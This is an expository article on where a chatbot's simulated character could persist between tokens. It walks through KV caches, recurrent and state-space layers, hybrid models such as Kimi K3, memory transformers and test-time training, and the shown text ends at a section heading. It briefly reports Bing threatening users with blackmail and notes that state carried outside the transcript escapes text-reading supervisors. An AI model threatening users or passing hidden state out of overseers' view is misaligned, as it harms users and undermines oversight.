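# Recurrent, state-space and memory-augmented language models: can a simulated character persist in hidden state?

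## Where could a simulated character persist between one word and the next?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build their chatbots on language models, and a person using one seems to be talking with somebody who has a name, a manner and a memory of what came earlier. But the program produces that speaker's words one small piece at a time, with a fresh run for each piece. The link between runs depends on the design. Most current models are transformers, which store numbers for every past piece of text. Others are recurrent, and keep only a fixed-size summary that they revise as they go. If the speaker has a continuity of its own, it must lie in something that passes from run to run. People who supervise these systems work largely by reading text, so they would miss anything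 that passes between runs without appearing there.

### One reply, token by token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) starts from an informal definition of a language model as a collection of conditional probabilities p(y | **y**), each giving the chance that the token y comes next after the string **y**. The probability of a whole string is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to a special token that marks the end. Each factor depends only on the string so far. The definition includes no hidden state, though a program may use one to compute the probabilities.

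Modern language models use neural networks. A network's weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in large models, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes in tokens and outputs probabilities.

Suppose a developer starts a conversation with the sentence "Mara keeps a lighthouse." and a user then types "Is the lamp lit?" If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and we leave out the labels that a real system adds to mark who is speaking, the network starts with ten tokens.

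In the first forward pass, the network processes all ten tokens together through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it. The better a key matches, the more its token's value contributes to the result, so the processing of "lamp" can draw on "lighthouse". After the last layer, the network turns its result for the final question mark into probabilities for the next token. These might be, for example, 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", with the rest spread over all other tokens. A separate step, sampling, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "Yes", the system appends "Yes" to the text and runs the network again. The transcript is the full sequence of input and output tokens.

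The second pass needs the keys and values of the ten earlier tokens. Those have not changed, since each token draws only on itself and on tokens before it, so the system saves them instead of working them out again. The saved store is the KV cache, for "key" and "value". *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on running several models together, puts the whole procedure in one line:

(y, ΔC) = F_θ(x, C_past)

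Here θ stands for the weights, x for the current input, C_past for the existing cache, y for the next token and ΔC for the new cache entries. Engineers call the first pass prefill and the later ones decode. Prompt tokens need no sampling, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) points out, but the network must still compute their keys and values because later tokens use them. The passes for Mara's reply run as follows.

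| Pass | New input | Cache entries per layer before the pass | Token drawn | Cache entries per layer after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | the ten prompt tokens | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | , | 11 |
| 3 | , | 11 | since | 12 |
| 4 | since | 12 | dusk | 13 |
| 5 | dusk | 13 | . | 14 |
| 6 | . | 14 | end symbol | 15 |

A newly drawn token has no cache entry until the next pass writes one. So the system keeps the word "since" as text and twelve cache entries per layer between "since" and "dusk". The weights are available to both passes. Nearly everything else the third pass computed is gone, including the probabilities from which the system drew "since" and the intermediate results in each layer that did not go into a key or value.

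The cache is much larger than the text it comes from. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. At that rate, the fifteen entries of the lighthouse exchange take up about 7.5 megabytes, for a text of under sixty characters. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, notes that the space needed grows in proportion to the number of tokens held, while the total amount of reading grows faster, because each new token requires reading all the earlier entries. In each layer, Mara's five decode passes read stored entries sixty times in total and add five new ones.

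Despite its size, the cache contains no information about the conversation beyond what the text and the weights determine, at least if the arithmetic is exact. The only random step in the loop is sampling the next token, and that token is added to the transcript.

### What a simulated character is

Mara is a simulated character, the speaker whose words a language model produces, as distinct from the network itself. Nobody wrote her answer, and no part of the network has the job of being her. The best-known account of this distinction is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). It starts with a network trained only to predict text. A developer makes this network into a dialogue agent by putting a preamble before the conversation, typically a short description of the agent and some sample dialogue, and by alternating the network's output with the user's.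 If the network has generalised well from its training text, the most plausible continuation is something that a person fitting the description might say, so the agent plays the part set out in the preamble. As the conversation proceeds, it extends or overwrites that description, so a user can steer the agent, knowingly or not, into a part its designers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues mention the version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that, in February 2023, reportedly threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with one of them.

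The comparison with an actor is limited, because an actor studies one character in advance and the network doesn't commit to any one character. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to think of a simulator, an idea they credit to the writer janus (2022). In their account, the simulator is the network together with the sampling loop and an interface, and the characters, or simulacra, arise only while it runs. The simulator has no aims of its own and no true voice behind the characters. It governs Mara's behaviour without being Mara, somewhat as the laws of motion govern a thrown ball.

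On this account, the text so far is compatible with many characters, and the simulator maintains a distribution over all of them, which Shanahan and colleagues call a superposition. Each draw narrows the distribution. After "Is the lamp lit?" it included versions of Mara who had lit the lamp and versions who had not, and the draw of "Yes" made the latter much less probable. If the draw had been "No", the reply might have continued with an excuse about the oil, and the user would have met a more careless keeper. The possible conversations form a tree, and sampling picks out one branch. Shanahan and colleagues use the guessing game of twenty questions to argue that no single character need have been fixed beforehand.

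Shanahan and colleagues' account covers only base models, meaning networks that have had no further training after learning to predict text. They allow that the line between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down in commercial chatbots, which have had a good deal more training. They also take no position on whether the network explicitly represents the characters inside itself. That matters little for describing behaviour, but it leaves open the main question of where a character persists, since a character represented inside the network could be carried from one pass to the next.

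### The text, the carried state and the weights

Three things are present at both "since" and "dusk": a particular model, a conversation-level system that preserves a transcript along with its prompts, settings and tools, and an execution whose later stages inherit state from earlier ones. Each has advocates who say it carries whatever continuity Mara has. Loi (2026) separates the same three levels in *This Is So Claude!*, a philosophical paper on how people recognise a chatbot's manner, and adds that naming the mechanisms does not settle which of them, if any, the user is talking to.

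The text is the most obvious candidate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), holds that the only continuity in a chatbot conversation is "a textual record of the conversation history". He concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion, since ten exchanges might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street agree that the hardware may be scattered but do not think this makes the companion an illusion. In their view, a character emerges between the user and the model, rather than inside a particular model, and the conversation records it, so a change of machine or even of model need not end it. David Chalmers takes a related position in his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describing the thing we address as a virtual entity bound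 to a conversation's memory thread.

Engineers already build persistent characters using text alone. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which has no memory of its own between sessions. Ada's software adds a fixed identity sentence to every call, gives each session a specification with eleven explicit values, and retrieves relevant memories of past sessions. The model's weights don't change, so anything Ada retains between sessions is stored as text.

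The weights are the same for every user and do not change during an ordinary conversation. They can hold dispositions, such as how lighthouse keepers in stories tend to talk, but not the fact that this keeper lit this lamp at dusk. They do seem to supply a character when the text stops supplying one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports tests on long-running agents whose persona depended on standing instructions (the system prompt). The persona was highly stable while those instructions stayed in place. After the researchers removed them, a rich conversation could sustain the persona for a time, while a short, automated exchange could let it lapse. Some agents then fell back on the model's trained default and introduced themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. This is decent evidence that text and weights both contribute, but it does not separate the effect of the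 text from that of the carried state, because in a transformer every word of the rich conversation was also present as cache entries.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that attention, through its queries, keys and values, carries representations resembling mental states forward from token to token, and that these connect the moments of a conversation more richly than the transcript alone could. They call the unit that persists a virtual instance. Loi reports that, on their view, a change of model breaks the virtual instance even if the user sees one unbroken conversation. Keeling and Street would count the character as possibly continuous in that case. The disagreement is therefore substantive, and it depends on whether the carried state contributes something that the text does not.

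### Three meanings of "cannot be read back from the text"

Let x be the transcript, θ the weights and s the carried state. The claim that s holds more than x could mean any of the following.

- *Legibility.* A person who reads x cannot see what s holds. The chance of 0.2 that Mara would have said "No" is a fact about the processing behind her reply, and no reader could find it in the words "Yes, since dusk."
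- *Recomputability.* Someone who has both x and θ cannot work out s. This would mean that s depends on something else as well, such as random numbers that nobody recorded.
- *Invertibility.* Someone who has s, and θ too, cannot recover x. This happens when two different transcripts lead to the same state.

A state is recomputable if it can be worked out from the text, and invertible if the text can be worked out from it. Legibility comes in degrees, because it depends partly on who is reading and with what tools. A design can fail one of these tests and pass another, as a few cases show, two of them hypothetical.

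| Carried state | Legible from the transcript? | Recomputable from transcript and weights? | Past text recoverable from the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last token | yes | yes | no |
| A transformer's KV cache | only in part | yes | in general, yes |
| A fixed-size recurrent state | only in part | yes | no, once texts are long enough |
| A KV cache with a little unrecorded random noise added | only in part | no | in general, yes |

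The answers for recomputability assume exact arithmetic. The KV cache generally passes the third test, because it has separate entries for each token, and in the first layer these depend only on the token and its position. Someone with the weights could therefore recover each token by trying the whole vocabulary until one matched. A recurrent state of fixed size must eventually fail that test, because a fixed number of bits can take only so many values, while the number of possible texts grows without limit. It passes the second test, because feeding the same text through the same network produces the same state again. The noisy cache passes the third test but fails the second, because the text can be recovered from it but the exact state cannot be recomputed from the text.

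Beckmann and Butlin call the connections in a transformer richer than the transcript alone could provide. This can be true if the transcript is taken without the weights, since it then leaves out a great deal. If the weights are included, the claim cannot hold under exact arithmetic, because the transcript and weights together determine everything in the cache. That need not defeat their argument, which concerns how earlier processing shapes later processing. A state can shape later processing whether or not someone else could recompute it.

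## How do transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models carry the past forward?

Any layer that brings earlier text to bear on the current token fits one general form. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe such a layer as a function with two inputs and two outputs:

(y_t, h_t) = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the list of numbers that represents token t as it enters the layer, and y_t is the updated list sent to the next layer. The layer receives the state h from the previous token, updates it and passes it to the next token. The function f is the same at every token. Designs differ in what h contains and how f changes it.

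### Attention over a growing cache

In a transformer, h is the KV cache. When the layer reaches "lamp" in the user's question to Mara, it adds that token's key k and value v to the cache and then uses the token's query q to form a weighted sum of all the stored values:

K_t = K_{t−1} with k_t added, V_t = V_{t−1} with v_t added

y_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

The dot product q_t · k_i multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the two point the same way. The formula for w_i, called the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Real layers also scale the scores by a constant and run several of these computations in parallel. Each computation, called a head, has its own queries, keys and values.

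Suppose the query for "lamp" scores 6 against the key of "lighthouse" and 0 against the other seven stored keys. The weight on "lighthouse" is then about 0.98. If a token fifty places later produces the same query, and all the keys in between also score 0, the weight is still about 0.88. The drop comes only from the larger number of keys, whatever the entry's age. The stored value for "lighthouse" hasn't changed. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about software for running language models, calls this kind of storage append-only. A server can therefore share one copy among all requests that begin with the same text.

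### One state, rewritten at every token

The classic recurrent network keeps a list of fixed length and rewrites it at each token, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). In the simplest version, the rule is

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

where W and U are trained weights and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. If h has a thousand entries after ten tokens, it still has a thousand after ten thousand. Whatever "lighthouse" contributed must go through W and the squeeze again at every later token. When W shrinks that contribution a little each time, it soon disappears. When W enlarges it, the squeeze flattens it against the limits. Training has the same trouble in reverse, since the signal that adjusts the weights has to travel back through all those steps.

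The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with this by adding a second list, the cell c, and controlling it with gates. In the version now standard, and leaving out constant offsets, the rule is

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1})

i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1})

o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1})

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1})

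h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of each old cell entry is kept, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell the rest of the network can use at this token. Suppose one cell entry is 1 because the lamp is lit. At a comma, the gates might be f = 0.99 and i = 0, which leaves 0.99. If the lamp then goes out in the text, the gates might be f = 0.05 and i = 0.9, with new content of −1, and the entry becomes 0.05 × 0.99 − 0.9 ≈ −0.85.

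The forget gate's effect compounds with each token. If its value a stayed at 0.9, content would lose half its weight every six or seven tokens, and after 50 tokens its weight would be 0.9^50, or about 0.005. At a = 0.99 the weight after 50 tokens would be 0.61, and at 0.999 it would be 0.95. Gates let the decay rate vary from token to token and from entry to entry, so the network doesn't have to use one rate for all content.

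The gates also make the LSTM slow to train. Each gate depends on h_{t−1}, so a computer can't work out the gates for token 500 before it has finished token 499. Transformers have no such chain within a layer, so they make much better use of hardware that does thousands of calculations at once.

### Mamba

State-space models avoid most of the delay by making the update linear in the state. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, uses the rule

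h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The layer computes the coefficients A_t, B_t and C_t from its input x_t and not from its own previous state. (In the upper layers x_t already reflects earlier tokens, through the states of the layers below, so the coefficients can still respond to context.) There is no squeeze between steps, and three tokens of the recurrence therefore unroll into a plain sum:

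h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

The weight on the first token is the product of all the A's that came after it. With A fixed at 0.9, as in the decay example, a token 50 steps back has a weight of about 0.005. Because the A's can be multiplied in any grouping, a computer can process a long training text in parallel.

In Mamba, each number in the state has its own decay factor, A = exp(−λ Δ_t). Training fixes λ, but the layer computes the step size Δ_t from the input at each token. With λ = 1, a step of 0.105 gives a factor of 0.9 and a step of 0.001 gives 0.999. A larger step also increases how much the token adds to the state. Fifty tokens of small talk with steps of 0.001 would therefore leave 95 per cent of the content about the lamp in place, and a single token with a large step could remove nearly all of it. The word "selective" in "selective state-space model" refers to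 this dependence on the input.

Later versions of Mamba changed how finely the state can decay, partly to suit the hardware. According to *The Hyperscale Lottery* (Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues, 2026), Mamba-2 replaced the separate decay factors for each channel with a single number so that graphics processors (GPUs) could compute the model with fast matrix multiplications. Mamba-3 processes a group of four inputs and outputs in each state update, which suits large data centres but roughly doubles the arithmetic of the update for a model with the same number of weights. *Mamba-3* (2026) also introduces complex-valued decay factors, which rotate a stored number as well as shrinking it, so the state can follow a repeating pattern as well as fade.

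### Gated DeltaNet

The design that has spread furthest among large models in 2026 started from attention. Suppose we drop the softmax and use the raw score q_t · k_i as the weight. The output is then Σ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i, and the query can move outside the sum:

y_t = S_tᵀ q_t, where S_t = Σ_i k_i v_iᵀ

Each term k_i v_iᵀ is a table of every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The layer can add these tables into one running matrix S as the tokens arrive, before it knows any later query. Softmax prevents this because its exponential and division tie every weight to the current query, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *Linear attention* is attention without the softmax. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) states in a lemma that a linear attention head of width d is a recurrent network with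 d² + d numbers of hidden state. The matrix accounts for d² of these numbers, and the other d are a running total that the paper's version of the formula needs for normalising.

Plain linear attention only adds to its state S, so a new fact does not overwrite an old one that it contradicts. For example, let "lamp" have the key (1, 0) and "door" the key (0, 1), with a value of 1 for lit or open and −1 for out or shut. After "the lamp is lit" and "the door is shut", S is (1, −1). If the lamp then goes out, linear attention adds −1 under the lamp's key and S becomes (0, −1). A query about the lamp now returns 0, an even mixture of lit and out.

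DeltaNet corrects the entry instead. It first reads what the state returns for the incoming key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), adds a decay of the whole matrix. In three steps:

S′ = α_t S_{t−1}

u_t = S′ᵀ k_t

S_t = S′ + β_t k_t (v_t − u_t)ᵀ

The layer computes α_t and β_t, which both lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. With α = β = 1, the layer reads 1 for the lamp and adds the difference of −2, so S becomes (−1, −1) and the lamp is out. With the more realistic values α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the lamp's entry decays from 1 to 0.9 and the update then takes it to −0.62, while the door's entry only decays from −1 to −0.9. Expanding the third line gives a term −β_t k_t u_tᵀ, which erases the old association, and a term β_t k_t v_tᵀ, which writes the new one.

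The correction leaves other stored values unchanged only when keys are at right angles. Suppose S is (−1, −1) and the text mentions a lit lantern, whose key (0.8, 0.6) resembles both of the others. With α = β = 1, the layer reads −1.4, adds 2.4 times that key, and leaves S at (0.92, 0.44). A query about the lamp now returns 0.92, although nobody relit it. Keys in real models typically have 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, and a long conversation has many more tokens than that.

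Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each row of the matrix its own decay rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet has one rate per head. One row can therefore keep its content across a whole document while another loses most of its content within a few tokens. *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converts a small transformer to KDA, sets the initial decay rates so that the median half-life is about 6.3 tokens, close to that of a = 0.9 in the example above. Training then has to lengthen the memory of the rows that need it. In Moonshot's latest models, a row's decay factor can't fall below exp(−5), or about 0.007, which limits how much one token can remove.

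Some evidence suggests that the finer control helps. In Moonshot's own tests, summarised by codepointer, models had to reproduce a palindrome, look up one of many keys and track a stack of items. KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every training length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which decays its state but has no erase step, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. These are short toy problems that Moonshot chose to test its own design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) is more persuasive because it comes from a different developer and uses ordinary benchmarks. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion weights improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the gate for erasing from the gate for writing, so a token can clear an old entry without writing much in its place.

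### How large is the carried state?

An illustrative state-space model with 64 layers, 5,120 channels per layer and 16 numbers per channel has a state of 64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers, or 10.5 megabytes at 16 bits each, however long the text. A comparable plain transformer has 64 layers and a width of 2,560, which is the width of such a state-space layer before it doubles its input internally. For each token, the transformer stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each in every layer, or 327,680 numbers in all. It stores as much as the state-space model at 16 tokens and more beyond that. Mara's exchange, with its fifteen cache entries, would take slightly less space than the state-space model's state.

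Current transformers cache less than this. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek devised, stores one short vector per token for all the heads to share and rebuilds the keys and values from it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses MLA in some layers and KDA in the rest, so it holds both a growing cache and a fixed-size state. Each KDA layer has 96 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix. codepointer puts the total for the 69 KDA layers at 221.55 mebibytes (about 232 megabytes) with 16-bit numbers, including small buffers for the last few inputs. The 24 MLA layers add 27,648 bytes per token.

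| Tokens so far | Illustrative state-space model | Plain transformer, same depth | Kimi K3, fixed part | Kimi K3, growing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 MB | 9.8 MB | 232 MB | 0.4 MB |
| 1,000 | 10.5 MB | 655 MB | 232 MB | 28 MB |
| 100,000 | 10.5 MB | 65.5 GB | 232 MB | 2.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 10.5 MB | 655 GB | 232 MB | 27.6 GB |

In K3, the growing part becomes larger than the fixed part after about 8,400 tokens. Some software stores the fixed part at 32 bits per number, which doubles its size. LMSYS reports about 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs, or about 432 in total, close to the 434 megabytes that the matrices alone need at that precision.

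These figures give each state's capacity, which it may not fill. K3's 69 layers of matrices come to about 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits per number. A token drawn from its vocabulary of about 160,000 takes at most 17.3 bits to record, so the text of a million-token conversation needs about 18 million bits, roughly a hundredth of the state's size. The fixed state is therefore large enough to hold every word. Any detail that K3's matrices lose within its context window is lost to the decay and the overlapping keys, so a fixed-size state can start to lose text before it runs out of bits.

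### Is a transformer a recurrent network too?

Textbooks usually contrast transformers, which have direct access to every past token, with recurrent networks, which have a state. Oren and colleagues argue that the contrast is overdrawn. They define a *multi-state* recurrent network, whose state is a matrix H_t with g(t) rows, where g may depend on the number of tokens. If g(t) = 1, this is the ordinary recurrent network. If g(t) never exceeds some number k, the network has a bounded memory. If g(t) = t, there is one row per token, and with H_t = (K_t, V_t) the update rule is exactly that of a transformer layer:

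(y_t, (K_t, V_t)) = f(x_t, (K_{t−1}, V_{t−1}))

On this definition, a transformer is a recurrent network whose state grows without limit. This holds whether or not the software keeps a cache, since a program that recomputes the old keys and values at every token calculates the same function.

A critic could reply that this stretches the word "recurrent" too far. A recurrent network was meant to get by with a fixed amount of memory, and a state with a row for every token looks more like a copy of the input. I think the argument is still useful because it makes the difference one of degree, which an engineer can vary by choosing k. Oren and colleagues limited the cache to k rows in existing models of about 7 billion weights, including Llama 2 and Mistral, without retraining them. Once the cache was full, their method dropped the row with the lowest attention score at each step. On a set of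 whole books, the models predicted text nearly as well with an eighth of the full 4,096 rows. Answering questions about scientific papers, where the model has to find a particular detail, took half the rows. In story writing, with GPT-4 as the judge, the full cache beat a 256-row cache in 47 per cent of comparisons but a 1,024-row cache in only 6 per cent. These 2023 models had short contexts, so the fractions may not hold for a model that reads a million tokens.

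In the multi-state view, a transformer's cache differs from a recurrent state in how easily a program can edit or rewind it. A cache stores each token in its own row, so a program can drop or copy one row without changing the others. A Gated DeltaNet state combines all the tokens in one matrix and can't be pruned token by token, so *TokenGate* (2026), which speeds up models by discarding unneeded tokens, has to build that state from the full prompt. To return a cache to the third token, a program deletes every row after it. LMSYS's engineers can't run a KDA state backwards, so they save copies at intervals and restart from the nearest one.

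However, a row depends on its own token alone only in the first layer. In higher layers, the row for "lamp" may include information from "lighthouse", so dropping the row for "lighthouse" may not remove every trace of the lighthouse from the cache.

Linear attention blurs the line between transformers and recurrent networks because the same layer can run with either a cache of all the keys and values or a single matrix S, and under exact arithmetic the outputs are identical. What the layer carries forward is therefore partly the programmer's choice. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the form of the carried state alone, including about whether a character persists in it.

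### Hybrids, and who uses them

Most large models with a recurrent state also keep some attention layers. A hybrid alternates the two, so the recurrent layers do most of the work cheaply and the attention layers can still fetch an exact earlier token. Kimi K3 is the largest example with public weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA. The configuration file that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page quotes puts attention at layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus the final layer, 93. (K3 also has connections that let a layer read the outputs of earlier layers for the same token, which affects how long a chain of computing it can run within one forward pass.)

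Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet in the same proportion. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which adapts these models to generate text differently, gives the layer counts.

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Layers with attention over past tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion weights | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 and 2 billion weights | 18 | 6 |
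| Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion weights | 24 | 8 |
| Zamba2, 1.2 billion weights | 32 | 6 |
| Zamba2, 7 billion weights | 68 | 13 |

The Zamba2 models use Mamba-2 layers and share their attention weights between blocks. Attention makes up about 16 per cent of their layers, based on counts in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), compared with about 25 per cent in the other models. The newer models cluster around three non-attention layers for each attention layer, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds a median attention share of one quarter across seven models from 2026.

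*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, concludes that a quarter is the right share of attention layers. It reports that an equal split wastes memory, that seven recurrent layers per attention layer hurt recall, and that three teams arrived at three to one independently. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate searches would be, because developers read one another's reports and two of the models in the table come from the same company. The guide also reports that removing the linear recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than 35,000-fold, against about 82-fold for removing the attention layers. The model does depend mostly on its recurrent layers, though removing three quarters of a network is bound to hurt more than removing one quarter.

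*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. A hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention beat a model with attention in every layer on eight of nine selected benchmarks, so the recurrent layers need not reduce quality. On seven of the nine, it also beat a hybrid that replaced Gated DeltaNet with *sliding-window attention*, which looks back only a fixed number of tokens.

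Some designers combine the recurrent state with windowed attention and leave out full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from the kind that K3 uses and tests it with a window of 2,048 tokens and five linear layers per window layer. Memory use in this arrangement stays constant however long the text is. Text from before the window can affect the current output only through the recurrent state or through information about that text held in entries still inside the window.

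Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a hybrid that people use, since Moonshot offers it through its own chat service and API. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) names GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with KDA layers. Older hybrids built on state-space layers include Zamba and AI21 Labs' Jamba, both listed in *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), and NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Mamba-3 is a type of layer that developers can build into a model, and its designers tested it both alone and in hybrids. Many companies don't disclose the architecture of their commercial models, so a list of known hybrids leans towards developers who publish their weights.

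According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, keeps K3's 69 recurrent KDA layers and replaces its 24 MLA attention layers with sparse attention. For each query, a trained selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. The other tokens stay in the cache, where the selector can still pick them at the next step.

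## How do memory modules, test-time learning and latent feedback add state to a transformer?

Moonshot replaced most of the attention layers in Kimi K3, but a transformer can also carry a compressed state with its attention layers intact. It can pass a few vectors from each stretch of text to the next, change some of its weights as it reads, or feed what it computed for one token into its processing of the next.

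The way these designs are trained matters as much as what they store. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. If gradients pass back through the carried state, an error at token 900 can change what the network learns to store at token 100. If they stop at the state, the network only gets better at using whatever the state holds.

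### Memory passed from one segment to the next

Some designs cut a long text into segments and process them in order. In *Memformer* (2020), the network encodes each segment while reading the memory left by the previous one, and writes an updated memory for the next. Its training method, memory replay back-propagation, saves the memory after each segment and recomputes the other intermediate results during the backward pass, so training can pass gradients across segments without storing every intermediate result.

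*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) puts the memory in the token sequence. It adds a group of extra vectors, called memory tokens, at the start of each segment and another of the same size at the end. The model reads and writes memory through ordinary attention, since the text can attend to the first group and the last group can attend to the text. The network's outputs for the last group then become the input to both groups in the next segment.

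Suppose a Recurrent Memory Transformer reads a 1,500-token story about Mara in three segments of 500 tokens, with ten memory tokens each. When it starts the second segment, all it has from the first is ten vectors. If they don't encode that the lamp was lit, the network can't recover that fact. An earlier design, Transformer-XL, stores vectors from the previous segment for every layer, so ten positions in a twelve-layer network take 120 vectors instead of ten. Transformer-XL also stops gradients at the stored vectors, whereas the Recurrent Memory Transformer lets them pass back through its memory.

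Later models divide the text into segments at different points. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) highlights a 2025 model that treats each sentence as a segment. Wherever the boundaries fall, this memory carries no information between tokens in the same segment, so they rely on attention for that.

### Memory written into the weights

The weights of a chatbot stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, but they don't have to. In *test-time training*, a program continues to train part of the network on the text it is reading. One version gives a layer a small network g, with weights W, and trains it to return each token's value when given that token's key:

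ℓ_t(W) = ‖g(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Here ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the step size. The layer does not store a list of past keys and values. To look something up, it runs g on a new query.

If g is just a matrix S, the gradient step becomes

S_t = S_{t−1} + 2η k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

This is DeltaNet's correction rule with β = 2η. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out this equivalence in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, and add that taking every gradient at the starting weights gives linear attention instead. The same calculation can therefore count as a training step or a state update, and weights that change during use are carried state in the same sense as a recurrent layer's matrix.

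Titans, a memory module from Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, uses the same error with a deeper g. Its update also keeps some momentum from earlier steps, so a surprising token affects how strongly the module stores the tokens after it. Each update shrinks the old weights a little so that stale content fades.

Tandon and colleagues drop the key-value error and train on the model's actual task, predicting the next token. They explain the idea with a network that has no attention. When this network reads "keeps", it has no access to the previous word, "Mara". But if it first predicts "keeps" from "Mara" and takes a gradient step on the error, its weights hold a trace of the pair.

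The full method, TTT-E2E, combines test-time learning with attention over the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on the average error over that batch. The steps change only one feedforward part in each of the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before deployment. The changed weights take part in every later prediction, so the model uses the stored text without a separate retrieval step.

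The model also trains on the text it generates, after each full batch of 1,000 tokens and before continuing. If such a model were playing Mara, her lines would change the weights that produce her later ones.

During the original training, developers treat each text as if it were a conversation, let the model update itself along the way, and adjust the starting weights so that the *updated* model predicts well. This requires gradients of gradients, because the training gradient passes through updates that each contain a gradient. Test-time updates helped the network without attention only slightly when its starting weights had been trained conventionally. With starting weights trained through the updates, it performed almost as well as a network with full attention.

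Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens and compared TTT-E2E with six baselines, including full attention, sliding-window attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had lower prediction error than full attention, and its advantage stayed constant as the text grew, while that of the recurrent baselines shrank or disappeared. Most of TTT-E2E's advantage came from the earlier tokens, and its error was close to that of full attention near the end of the text. TTT-E2E also ran 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

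TTT-E2E predicted text well on average but was poor at exact recall. In a test with a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved the key 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 per cent, about the same as sliding-window attention alone. A model like this might keep Mara's way of speaking but lose the name of her boat.

*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model select the relevant spans of a long text and then take gradient steps on those spans alone.

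### Clearing the cache after "sleep"

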